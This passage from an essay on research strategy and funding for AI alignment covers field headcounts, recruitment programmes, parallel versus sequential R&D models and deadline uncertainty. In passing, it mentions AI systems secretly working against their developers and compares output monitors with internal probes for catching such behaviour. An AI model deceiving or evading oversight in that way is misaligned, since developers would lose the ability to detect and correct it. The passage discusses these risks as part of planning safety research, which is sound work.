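The narrowing is small, and the study can't show that AI caused all of it. AI works best where there is plenty of data, so scientists in fields with well-studied topics may find it easier to use. The large career benefits probably have other causes too, since ambitious and well-funded scientists may adopt new tools first. Most of the period the study covers came before AI agents that can run their own experiments.

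In alignment research, these agents could have a stronger effect than the tools in the study. They make the most progress on problems a benchmark can score, and they tend to converge when they can read each other's results. A researcher who needs only a week to test fifty ways to reduce flattery may stop working on a question that no benchmark measures. This is speculation, but a funder could check it by comparing the topics research groups chose before and after they began using agents.

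### How many people work on each approach

An accurate count of who works on what would help researchers find uncrowded approaches, but the available counts disagree. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people work on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, and that about 500 more do non-technical work such as policy. Interpretability and the safety of language models were among the largest technical categories.

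The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* counted more than 500 people on training methods alone. If both counts used the same definitions, fewer than 100 people would remain for interpretability, evaluations, control, scalable oversight and theory combined, which is hard to believe. The main difficulty is probably deciding who counts as an alignment researcher, since training a chatbot to follow instructions can be classed as either alignment research or product development.

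Training methods have about 45% of the people in the technical field if McAleese's 600 include none of the 500, and 83% if the 600 include all of them. The true share is probably closer to 45%, since McAleese found large numbers of people in other categories. Even at that share, training methods seem to have far more people than any other approach.

A lopsided split can be good, and Kitcher's planner also put more people on the better method. But suppose one approach has 500 people, a theoretical one has five, and returns are logarithmic, as in the earlier example with 30 researchers. This split is best only if the larger approach is about 84 times as valuable as the smaller one at equal size. Few people could be that confident about which approach will matter.

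Companies also have a commercial reason to improve training methods, because a chatbot that follows instructions sells better. They will probably fund this work whatever anyone else does. A charity or government can therefore often add more by supporting approaches that companies would neglect.

Spending is even harder to break down by approach than the number of researchers. Outside funders publish some figures. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million in 2025 for technical safety research in 21 areas. The large laboratories don't publish a comparable breakdown of their alignment spending, although they employ many of the researchers and own the computers and models that many experiments need.

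This gives a few companies a lot of influence over how varied the field is. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team and promised it a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to then. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, after both its leaders had left. Fifty small groups with separate funders would be less likely to change direction at the same time.

The laboratories also influence people they don't employ permanently, such as their fellows. A student who wants a job at a laboratory has good reason to study what it already values. On the other hand, a large laboratory can easily give an unusual approach the small team it needs to get started, though whether it does depends on a few managers.

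### Attempts to bring in different people

Adam Shimi ran the Refine programme from August to October 2022 at Conjecture, an AI company in London, to find people with unusual ways of thinking about alignment. It was meant to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own, rather than more people to work on established ones. The five participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and the basic ideas of alignment, then ten weeks developing ideas, writing about them and getting feedback.

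Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that none of the programme's five participants met its original aim. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing a direction, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. The group published about 25 posts, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

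Shimi mainly blamed recruitment and selection. He had advertised in places popular with effective altruists and rationalists, who already supply many alignment researchers, so the applicants were alike in many ways. There was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist, for example. He also thought the programme should have selected more for traits such as the ability to generate ideas and tolerate the difficulties of independent work, and should have taught the existing research sooner.

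Shimi decided against a second group partly because doing it properly would have taken more effort. Another programme, SERI MATS, was already training many new researchers and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas. He also came to doubt the goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought this might be reasonable if there were plenty of time, but he preferred to work on the question himself.

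Five people are too few to show whether this kind of programme works. If one participant in ten would normally develop a radically new agenda, a group of five would produce no such agenda 59% of the time. The result is stronger evidence against a success rate of one in three, which would give zero out of five only 13% of the time. Shimi also judged the outcomes within weeks of the programme's end, and new research directions often take years.

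Some participants did later help start unusual work. Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal, an organisation for highly theoretical alignment research, in 2023. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel co-authored a 2024 paper that applied a theory from physics to language models. But two of the five had been closely involved with alignment before Refine, so nobody knows how much of this would have happened without it.

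The 2024 paper is also one of the better-known results connected with PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which has run fellowships since 2022 for researchers from fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature and society. The paper's first author, the neuroscientist Adam Shai, did part of the work as a PIBBSS affiliate.

Shai and his colleagues trained small networks to predict sequences produced by a process with hidden states. Computational mechanics, a theory from physics, predicts how an ideal observer's beliefs about those states change with each new symbol. When plotted as points, these beliefs can form a fractal. The researchers found the same fractal in the networks' internal activity. Someone who knew only machine learning would have had little reason to look for it.

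This is a good example of a new kind of evidence that came from an outside field, but the networks were small, and the researchers knew the hidden process in advance, which they wouldn't with a commercial chatbot. The project had also begun with another funder's money. It shows that recruiting from other fields can produce something new. We can't tell how often it does, because programmes tend to publicise their successes more than the fellows who went back to their old jobs.

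PIBBSS brought together a more varied group than Refine, but Conjecture notes that it too had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. A sociologist has to learn a lot of unfamiliar material before she can tell whether her expertise is useful. She may also risk her career by leaving a field where she has a reputation.

AISI's Alignment Project lowers both barriers. Its research agenda has separate sections for fields such as economics, complexity theory and cognitive science, and each section describes alignment problems in terms that people in that field already use. Researchers can also apply from their own universities, so an economist can work on alignment for a year or two without giving up economics. These features probably help explain why the project attracted applicants from so many institutions, while Refine struggled to reach beyond two communities.

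A wide range of applicants doesn't guarantee a wide range of research, because a specialist may choose the part of an agenda closest to her existing work. AISI announced the grants only in February 2026, so it is too early to judge their results. Two early signs will be whether the economists and other newcomers keep working on alignment after their grants end, and whether researchers in other fields use their findings.

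## Running approaches at once or in turn before a deadline

A field with varied researchers can pursue different approaches at the same time, or try one and see whether it works before funding the next. Trying approaches in turn usually costs less, but it takes longer, which matters if results must arrive by a certain date to affect the AI systems they were meant for.

### Four approaches and eight years

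Suppose four approaches each take one team two years, and each has an independent 30% chance of working. If the field tries all four, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

If four approaches each take a team two years and have an independent 30% chance of success, one team trying them in turn may need eight years. But the team stops at its first success, so it makes 1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ = 2.53 attempts on average and uses about 5.1 team-years. Four teams working at once finish in two years and always use eight team-years. Two teams could also try two approaches at once, then the other two if both fail.

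| Plan | Success by year 2 | Success by year 4 | Success by year 8 | Average team-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team, in turn | 30% | 51% | 76% | 5.1 |
| Two teams, two rounds | 51% | 76% | 76% | 6.0 |
| Four teams at once | 76% | 76% | 76% | 8.0 |

Adding a second team saves up to four years and takes about one extra team-year. Going from two teams to four saves at most two more years and takes another two team-years.

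The time saved by running approaches at once depends on the approaches being different. Four teams working on the same unworkable approach would all fail. Even if an approach is workable, four teams can't necessarily finish two years of work on it in six months, because some experiments can't start until others have ended.

Running approaches at once also gives up the chance to learn from failures. Suppose each failure teaches researchers enough to raise the next approach's probability of success by ten percentage points, from 30% for the first approach to 60% for the fourth. One team trying the four in turn has a 92% probability of eventual success and uses 4.7 team-years on average. Four teams that start together can't use these lessons, so the probability that at least one succeeds is still 76%.

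*Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* uses "selectionism" for pursuing several approaches independently and picking the best one afterwards, and "trial and error learning" for adjusting both actions and targets as new information arrives. A field can combine the two strategies by running several approaches at once and letting each team change its plans when another team learns something.

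### Building more than one prototype

Economists began to study this choice when the United States was spending heavily on new weapons. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects mainly for the early, cheap stages of development. He thought the case for them was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost.

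*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes an example that Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each has a 40% chance of being a good design, which would take another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, finishing it would take another $100 million and 50 months. The air force completes only one aircraft, choosing a good design if it has one.

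The last column of the table adds $1 million for every month the project takes, as Nelson did to account for the cost of delay.

| Prototypes | Average development cost | Average time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
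| Up to three in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one. The second costs $10 million, but it saves $12 million on average by lowering the chance of having only bad designs from 60% to 36%. Building three at once is best if a month's delay costs $1 million.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option in the last row, in which the air force builds one prototype and, if it is bad, abandons it and builds another before committing to full development. This is the cheapest plan in the table, but also the slowest. It beats building two prototypes at once only if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million.

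An alignment funder could similarly pay for several short pilot studies and then expand the best one. In Nelson's example, though, test flights reveal for certain which kind of design the air force has. A pilot study on a small language model may not show whether a method will work on a much more capable model, and being less informative makes the study less valuable, even if it is cheap.

Scherer also calculated how much a developer gains by spreading trials over several rounds. Each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. For each number of rounds, he found the number of trials that maximized expected profit.

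| Rounds, one year each | Most trials needed | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 108 | 66% | 1.00 years |
| Two | 174 | 83% | 1.42 years |
| Three | 222 | 89% | 1.70 years |
| Four | 264 | 93% | 1.92 years |

In Scherer's analysis, going from one round to two raised profits substantially, but a third or fourth added little. The developer can plan more trials when they are spread over several rounds, because an early success makes the later ones unnecessary. Scherer assumed that nobody learns from failed trials, so the real advantage of a second round could be larger.

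If there is time for several rounds, the early ones should be smaller. In a 1966 paper, Scherer looked for the cheapest way to reach a 95% chance of success within six periods when each project had a 5% chance of succeeding. The cheapest schedule ran 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. An alignment funder might struggle to copy this schedule, because it requires almost three times as many trained teams in the last period as in the first. But Scherer found that modest departures from it added little to the cost.

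### Which approach to try first

If a field can pursue only one approach at a time, it has to choose an order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, represented approaches as closed boxes. Opening a box costs c and reveals the reward x inside. The searcher can stop at any time and keep the best reward found so far.

Weitzman gave each box a "reservation price", z. If delay has no cost, z is the value for which

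c = E[max(x − z, 0)].

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box would improve on a reward of z that the searcher already had. With a reward of exactly z, she would be indifferent between opening the box and stopping. The best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation price, and to stop when the best reward found is higher than the reservation price of every closed box.

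In Weitzman's example, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product. Developing the alpha process costs 15 and takes one period, and the process will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Developing the omega process costs 20 and takes two periods. It has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone is worth 19.7.

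Even so, the company should try omega first. After adjusting for interest, omega's reservation price is 58.0 and alpha's is 55.8. If omega succeeds, the company doesn't need alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 on average, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The difference is tiny here, but more generally, a risky approach with a large possible reward often belongs early in the search.

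If every success is worth the same amount, R, the reservation price is R − c/p, where p is the chance of success. The searcher should therefore begin with the approach that has the highest p/c. For example, an approach with a 10% chance of success that takes one team-year should come before one with a 30% chance that takes four.

A deadline can reverse the order. If the company has time for only one project, it should choose alpha, because there will be no second attempt if omega fails. Weitzman notes that a binding time limit generally favours less risky options. The exception is a safe option whose result would be useless, like the earlier method that reliably scores 80 when only 100 would help.

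Weitzman's rule also assumes the rewards are independent. If they were correlated, he thought it would probably be better to start with a box whose contents reveal a lot about the others. The earlier example of five approaches with one shared assumption shows why. Each starts with a 20% chance of working, but after one fails, the next one's chance drops to 15%. After three failures it is 7%, so a funder trying them in turn would switch to an independent approach with a 10% chance. A funder who started all five at once would already have paid for the last two.

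When approaches are correlated, someone working in turn can use one member of a family to learn about the rest, but someone who has to choose everything at the start needs to include approaches that could succeed for different reasons.

### How the Manhattan Project made its bomb material

The United States faced this choice during the Second World War. To build an atomic bomb, it needed either uranium with a high proportion of the rare isotope uranium-235, or plutonium, which reactors can make from ordinary uranium. Nobody had produced enough of either.

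Scherer reports that the American authorities initially backed five methods. In May 1942, they expected each to cost about $100 million. Three would separate the two main isotopes of uranium. Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter isotope crosses slightly faster. Electromagnetic separation bends beams of charged uranium with magnets, and centrifuges spin the gas so that the heavier isotope moves outwards. The other two would make plutonium in different kinds of reactor.

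The ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, the favourites were gaseous diffusion and centrifuges. Centrifuges proved too difficult, and the authorities cancelled the planned centrifuge plant in November 1942. If they had backed only the two favourites, one would have failed within a year. Other countries later made centrifuges work, so the method was feasible but not ready in time.

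Four methods continued into production, and some turned out to be more useful together. Gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation both contributed to the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb, with partly enriched uranium from one process going into the other. The project also kept two bomb designs. One fired two pieces of uranium together like a gun, and the other, which the United States used at Nagasaki, compressed plutonium with explosives.

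Lenfle's *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (2011) uses the Manhattan Project as a case study in running approaches at once. But the project's managers combined parallel trials with trial and error, according to a paper by Lenfle and a co-author quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* (2020). Lenfle also contrasts the Manhattan Project with the Polaris missile project, whose managers concentrated on controlling the design process.

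The government accepted the cost because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first, which it thought could be disastrous. Spending an extra $100 million on a method that might save a year seemed reasonable. The whole project eventually cost about $2 billion. The decision to fund several methods fits Scherer's general finding that a programme should run more approaches at once when success is worth more and when any single attempt is less likely to succeed.

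The Manhattan Project is only one success, so it can't show how often running approaches at once works. It also had two advantages that alignment research often lacks. Its managers could measure how much uranium-235 a plant produced, while alignment researchers may be unable to tell whether a method has made a highly capable model safe. The managers could also spend money to build more plants, but money helps less when only three people understand an approach.

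### What a short deadline rules out

A short deadline makes it more valuable to run different approaches at once, but it also leaves fewer approaches that can finish in time. Suppose two approaches take two years each, one takes six and one takes ten, and each independently has a 30% chance of working. With ten years available, the field can start all four immediately and have a 76% chance of at least one success. With only three years, the two slower approaches can't finish, and the chance falls to 51%.

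The quick approaches may also share an assumption, since researchers can usually get results fastest by experimenting on existing models. In this example, both quick approaches might work only if future systems are similar to those models. If there is a 50% chance that they will be, and each approach has a 60% chance of working if they are, the field's chance of success drops further, to 42%.

Newcomers, like slow approaches, may not produce results before a near deadline. A biologist who needs a year to learn the basics of alignment can't finish a two-year project before a deadline two and a half years away. If the deadline were ten years away, her training would take up only a tenth of the time.

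In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, considered when different kinds of work on existential risks are most useful. He identified five effects:

- **Nearsightedness:** people know less about distant problems, so early work may address the wrong ones.
- **Course setting:** it is easier to change the direction of an effort before it becomes large.
- **Self-improvement:** skills that people learn early make all their later work better.
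- **Growth:** people who join early can bring in and train others.
- **Serial depth:** some work consists of many steps that have to happen in order, so it must start early.

The first effect favours waiting, while the other four favour starting some kinds of work early. Serial depth also limits what extra teams can achieve. If a theory needs five discoveries, each depending on the one before, five teams can't each make one at the same time.

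Ord recommended putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the decade that ended in 2024, and more into direct research after that. A funder who accepts his schedule should now give more weight to direct research, although training will remain worthwhile if the deadline is far away.

### Plans for a deadline a few years away

If money is plentiful and time is short, a failed grant hurts a funder less than a wasted year. This is a reason to make many small grants to approaches that are unlikely to fail together, including exploratory ones whose results applicants can't specify in advance. The funder could review the grants after six to twelve months and expand the ones that produced something useful. Two-round plans like this did almost as well as longer plans in Scherer's calculation. But if the deadline is two years away, a one-year first round uses half the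 time.

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn takes a narrower view of what to fund. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He wrote that an AI able to replace a top researcher at a leading laboratory could plausibly exist by 2027, and asked what a laboratory should do if it had two or three years and would accept a delay of no more than three months.

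Hobbhahn assumes researchers will have only better versions of today's tools, with no major breakthroughs. He prioritizes security and making sure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research isn't secretly working against its developers. He still wants some work on interpretability and scalable oversight, but he thinks working out the fundamentals first is "too risky of a bet" if time is short.

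This plan reduces the variety of research but not of safeguards. Hobbhahn wants developers to choose safeguards based on strong evidence that the safeguards' failures are uncorrelated, or even that one tends to work when another fails. He admits that his plan mostly stacks different measures in the hope that they will cover each other's weaknesses. He suggests checking, for example, whether monitors that read a model's outputs miss the same cases as probes of its internal activity.

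Such a test could take months rather than years, so it fits the plan well. The decision to put less into fundamentals is harder to judge because it depends on the deadline. By October 2026, only 3 to 15 months of Hobbhahn's two to three years remained. A two-year theoretical project started now would miss that deadline, but it might be very useful if the real deadline is five years later than he estimated.

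### Whether AI systems could finish slow research

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that slow research can be useful even if people have no time to finish it. Later AI systems could continue it, much as the automated researchers described earlier developed short directions from humans. The better people understand an approach by then, the more precisely they can tell an AI what to work on, and the less they have to rely on its judgement about which research is worth doing.

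He thinks this applies especially to decision theory and to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make choices. People might need decades to turn work in these areas into practical methods. The argument matters less for interpretability and control, which may be useful sooner. Hobbhahn had already considered something similar, suggesting that researchers might write 100 project proposals for AIs to carry out, though he hadn't thought through the objections.

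One commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that short deadlines still make slow research perhaps ten times less useful. Such research takes time away from policy and the safety of existing models, and an unfinished theory might point AI systems in the wrong direction. The factor of ten is only a guess, but he is right that being better than nothing isn't enough to justify funding an approach.

Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to tell the AIs to do the research, and the leaders of AI laboratories probably won't spend computing power on an approach they don't respect. He concluded that researchers who hope to hand their work over to AIs should make it credible to those leaders. This could reduce variety, since the approaches that most need a successor are often unpopular.

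John Wentworth disagreed because he expects at least one company to keep selling access to nearly the best models, which would let outside researchers run the work themselves. Lucas Teixeira replied that if AI starts to automate research, the companies may reserve most of their computing power for their own projects. The value of an unfinished approach therefore depends partly on how much computing it needs. A modest budget may be enough to have an AI extend a mathematician's proof, but not to train the large models that another theory requires.

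It also depends on whether anyone can check the results. People who have already spent years on a question would be better able to notice a persuasive mistake in an AI's work on it. This is a good reason to keep a few researchers on slow approaches, even if AI systems will eventually do most of the work.

### When nobody knows the deadline

So far, each plan has had a fixed deadline, but no funder knows the real one. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) estimates when AI will be powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% chance that it takes between 3 and 100 years.

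Ord compares this with other forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. The researcher Ege Erdil gives a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, because these forecasts concern different levels of ability, but each forecaster is also very uncertain about his own date.

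This uncertainty can change which projects are worth funding. Ord sees about a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a project that takes five years keeps about 80% of its expected value. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the same project would probably finish too late. Ord thinks that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that it comes too late. His examples of such slow options include writing books, founding research fields and training students.

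In the example with four approaches, suppose the deadline is equally likely to be two, four or eight years away. One team trying the approaches in turn has an average chance of success of 52%, two teams working in two rounds have 68%, and four teams working at once have 76%. Two rounds are a reasonable compromise if the funder is short of money. If success is worth a great deal to her, she should still start all four at once.

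The chance of a long deadline can also justify slow research even if AI systems can't help finish it. Suppose a slow approach is worth 10 if people have time to finish it and nothing otherwise, while a quick approach is worth 2 either way. The slow approach is better unless the chance of a short deadline exceeds 80%. If AI systems could preserve a tenth of its value under a short deadline, as Charbel-Raphaël's estimate suggests, the threshold would rise only to 89%. In this example, the chance of a long deadline does more to justify the slow approach than the possibility of handing the work to AI systems.

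Some people think funders should focus on short deadlines even if long ones are more likely. A commenter on Ord's essay argued that short deadlines are more dangerous, that it is easier to plan for a world like today's, and that work aimed at a short deadline is usually still useful if the deadline turns out to be long. The commenter put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and about 50% within five.

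Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the chance of each deadline from how much good someone could do under it. If a short deadline has a 20% chance, work that helps only then has to do at least four times as much good as work that helps only with a longer one to be worth prioritizing. The commenter's last argument weakens this requirement, because work that helps in both cases doesn't need such a large advantage. That argument applies well to a better test for deception, which could be useful under either deadline, but less well to an arrangement that depends on one company's current managers, which may be useless in ten years.

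There may also be more than one deadline. In reply to Nesov, David Manheim argued that AI far beyond human ability could take a long time to arrive even if systems close to human ability appear soon. A method that is too late for the near-human systems might still help with the more capable ones. A funder should therefore ask which system a project is for before rejecting it as too slow.

In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord continued to argue for uncertainty about the date, saying that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away. Political decisions could also move the date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself. Later that month, President Trump said the United States would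 not be "putting on brakes".

If a slowdown moved the deadline from two years to four, one team trying approaches in turn would raise its chance of success from 30% to 51%, and two teams would raise theirs from 51% to 76%. Four teams that had already tried all four approaches would gain nothing from the extra time alone. But if they had four more independent approaches ready, each with the same 30% chance, they could reach 94%.

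## Dividing a fixed number of researchers

How many people a funder should put on each approach depends on the likely deadline, but also on diminishing returns, shared assumptions and minimum team sizes. These factors sometimes push the answer in opposite directions. An example with 60 researchers shows how much each one matters.

### Sixty researchers and two approaches

A funder has 60 equally good researchers and two independent approaches. With n researchers, approach A succeeds with probability

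0.4(1 − e^(−n/20)),

and approach B succeeds with probability 0.2(1 − e^(−n/20)). With unlimited people, A would have a 40% chance of working and B would have a 20% chance. Twenty people bring either approach 63% of the way to its limit. The field needs only one of the two to work.

The third column of the table assumes that B will be ready before the deadline. The last column gives it a 50% chance of being ready, which halves its chance of being useful.

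| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of success if B is ready in time | Chance of success if B has a 50% chance of being ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 48 | 12 | 42.1% | 39.2% |
| 40 | 20 | 42.9% | 38.7% |
| 30 | 30 | 41.8% | 36.4% |
| 0 | 60 | 19.0% | 9.5% |

If B is certain to be ready by the deadline, the best split is 40 researchers on A and 20 on B, even though A is twice as promising. If B has a 50% chance of being ready, the best split is 48 on A and 12 on B. If that chance is below about 16%, B should get no researchers.

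As in the earlier example with 30 researchers, the exact split matters less than having a reasonable number of people on B. A funder who chooses 40 to 20 and then learns that B has an even chance of being late loses only half a percentage point compared with the best split. If B's limit turns out to be 30% rather than 20%, the best split is 34 to 26, and 40 to 20 again loses less than half a point, while putting everyone on A would lose more than nine.

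### The rule of equal marginal value

These figures come from asking whether moving one person would help. Let x be the number of people on A and y the number on B, and write A(x) and B(y) for the two chances of success. The chance that at least one approach works is

1 − [1 − A(x)][1 − B(y)].

One more person on A raises A(x) by roughly its slope, A′(x). This helps the field only in cases where B fails, so that person's marginal value is A′(x)[1 − B(y)]. The marginal value of one more person on B is B′(y)[1 − A(x)]. If the first is larger, the funder should move someone from B to A, and if the second is larger, she should move someone the other way. At the best split neither move helps, so the two are equal:

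A′(x)[1 − B(y)] = B′(y)[1 − A(x)].

The exception is an approach that should get no one, because its first person would add less than the last person adds elsewhere. With all 60 people on A, the last one adds 0.1 percentage points, while the first person on B would add 0.6, so B should get at least one person.

In this example the slopes are 0.02e^(−x/20) and 0.01e^(−y/20). After the terms common to both sides cancel, the rule becomes

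e^((x − y)/20) = (0.4/0.6) / (0.2/0.8) = 8/3.

The right-hand side is the odds that A would work with unlimited people, divided by the same odds for B. A should therefore have 20 ln(8/3), or 19.6, more people than B, regardless of the total number of people. A funder who hires one person at a time should put the first 20 on A and then alternate between the two, so that A has 40 and B has 20 when the total reaches 60. If B has only an even chance of being ready, A's lead grows to 36. If B's chance is 16%, the lead grows to 60, so B gets none of the 60 people.

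Kitcher's example of the chemists used the same kind of curve. But at most one of their methods could work, so his answer used the ratio of the probabilities instead of the odds.

Funders can also spend money on something other than the two approaches. *Prioritization when size matters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends investing until the marginal value of a dollar equals its marginal opportunity cost. If the sixtieth alignment researcher would add more by working on computer security, the funder should stop at fifty-nine.

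### When B depends on A's assumption or needs a minimum team

Suppose instead that both approaches depend on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. To keep their overall chances the same, each is twice as likely to work if the assumption is true and certain to fail if it is false. The best split becomes 48 to 12, and the chance of success falls to 38.8%. That is less than one percentage point higher than A could achieve alone, compared with almost five when the approaches were independent.

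If the assumption had only a 42% chance of being true, no researchers should work on B. A would then almost certainly work whenever the assumption held, and B would succeed only in those same cases, so it would add little. If B could instead work only when A's assumption was false, the best split would be 37 to 23, with a 47.4% chance of success. How B relates to A therefore matters more here than the exact split.

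A minimum team size for B changes nothing if it is 20 or lower, since B already has 20 people. If B needs at least 25 people to produce anything, the funder should give it 25, and the chance of success is still 42.6%. B is worth staffing if its minimum is 40 or lower. Above that, taking so many people from A lowers the chance of success by more than B raises it.

The worst choice is to give B some researchers but fewer than it needs. If B needs 20 people and gets 10, the chance of success is 36.7%, which is lower than if B had none. The funder can't detect this with the rule of equal marginal value, because each of the first 19 people on B seems to add nothing. She has to compare whole plans in which B has either no one or a full team.

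A slow approach that needs a large team can be a bad choice even if the funder would accept either problem by itself. If B has an even chance of missing the deadline, for example, it is worth staffing only if it needs at most 24 people, rather than 40.

### Too few mentors

The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, but most new ones need someone experienced to guide them. MATS, which trains alignment researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety in late 2025. It reports that a shortage of senior people limits how fast technical organisations can grow, even when they have money. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations mostly hire people who need little supervision.

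These are impressions from interviews rather than measurements, and MATS didn't estimate how many juniors are too many. But the problem is probably worse for an unusual approach, because only one or two people may be qualified to supervise it.

If each mentor can guide four others and B has only one mentor, B can use five people. The remaining 55 go to A, and the field's chance of success is 40.2%. A second mentor would let B grow to ten people and raise the chance to 41.7%. Another ordinary researcher in A would raise it by only about 0.1 percentage points. A funder who wants variety may therefore do more good by persuading one senior person to start a group than by advertising ten fellowships.

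The Alignment Project tries to supply some of this guidance from outside. UK AISI offers grantees an experienced researcher to discuss ideas with throughout a project. This should help an economist who is new to alignment, though it takes up the time of the same scarce senior researchers.

### Reviewers who don't know the subject

A funder also needs reviewers who can tell good unfamiliar proposals from bad ones. Suppose reviewers understand A well but choose so poorly on B that only two in five of the people they fund there do useful work. The best split is then about 46 people on A and 14 on B, and the chance of success is 39.1%. Poor selection removes more than three quarters of the benefit B would have brought.

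Few people make these decisions. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that the field has only a few dozen grantmakers worldwide, many with little professional experience. Adding a subject to a funding call also takes work. According to MATS's description of a placement at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), writing one section of a call usually involves a long literature review and getting opinions from many outsiders.

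When reviewers lack time, they have good reason to favour research areas they already know. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) says that its list of research areas is biased towards those familiar to its grant evaluators. It marks eight of the 21 areas as favourites and warns of a high bar for three others: new ways to align superintelligence, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and language models built to be easier to interpret.

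A high bar for speculative work can be sensible, since weak proposals are common and hard to spot. But in the same call, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that none of the approaches under discussion might be enough for a superintelligent system. If none is, the proposals that would add most to the portfolio must also clear the highest bar. Open Philanthropy did encourage variety within a familiar area, by asking for ways to find a model's internal features other than sparse autoencoders, the most widely studied method.

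A quicker way to judge unfamiliar work is to find a reviewer who understands it and judge the reviewer. In his announcement of *Lightcone Commons*, a funding platform launched in 2026, Oliver Habryka suggests that donors budget about 10 hours to choose evaluators they trust, or about 50 hours to pick projects themselves. However, a donor who can't judge a theory may also struggle to judge the theorist who recommends it.

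### Weak projects excused as diversity

The example shows that the absence of other people working on a project is a weak reason to pursue it. When 60 people are available and one approach is as good as A, it is worth assigning a first researcher to an independent approach that develops at the same rate only if that approach would have more than about a 3% chance of working with unlimited people. An approach that works only where A's assumption is false still needs a chance of about 2%.

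A funder can ask applicants to name a situation in which the main approaches would fail and theirs would work. Applicants should also describe a result they could get within a year or two that would persuade them to stop. A theorist may be unable to promise a useful method by then, but she can usually say which lemma or example would show that her idea was mistaken. If she can't, the funder has no way to tell slow progress from no progress.

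### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy's worldview diversification is the best-known policy of spreading philanthropic money. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. One worldview might favour charities for the global poor, another farm animal welfare, and another reducing the risk of global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy put substantial resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

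Karnofsky's argument depends on strong uncertainty about which worldview is best and on strongly diminishing returns within each. He guessed that in causes like these, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a given sum does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Spending ten such sums on the best worldview would do 10 units of good, while spending one on each worldview would do 14.

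An equal split isn't the best option either. If the tenfold rule held at every scale, the optimal split would equalize marginal value by giving the best worldview about 53% of the money and each of the others about 5%, for a total of 15.7 units. Karnofsky didn't claim that resources should be divided evenly, and he warned that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

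He wrote about causes, so only some of his reasons apply to alignment approaches. One reason involves people with different values agreeing, before they know who will be rich, that whoever ends up with most of the money should spend some of it on the others' priorities. Interpretability and theory researchers usually want the same outcome, so they have little need for such an agreement.

Two of his other reasons apply well. A funder who keeps some expertise in several areas can expand quickly in one of them if it starts to look more promising. She can also learn more about her own judgement. If she puts all her money into one project that is unlikely to succeed, she learns very little if it fails. Suppose she instead funds ten independent projects and estimates that each has a 20% chance of success. If her estimates were right, all ten would fail only about 11% of the time, so ten failures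 would give her a reason to doubt them.

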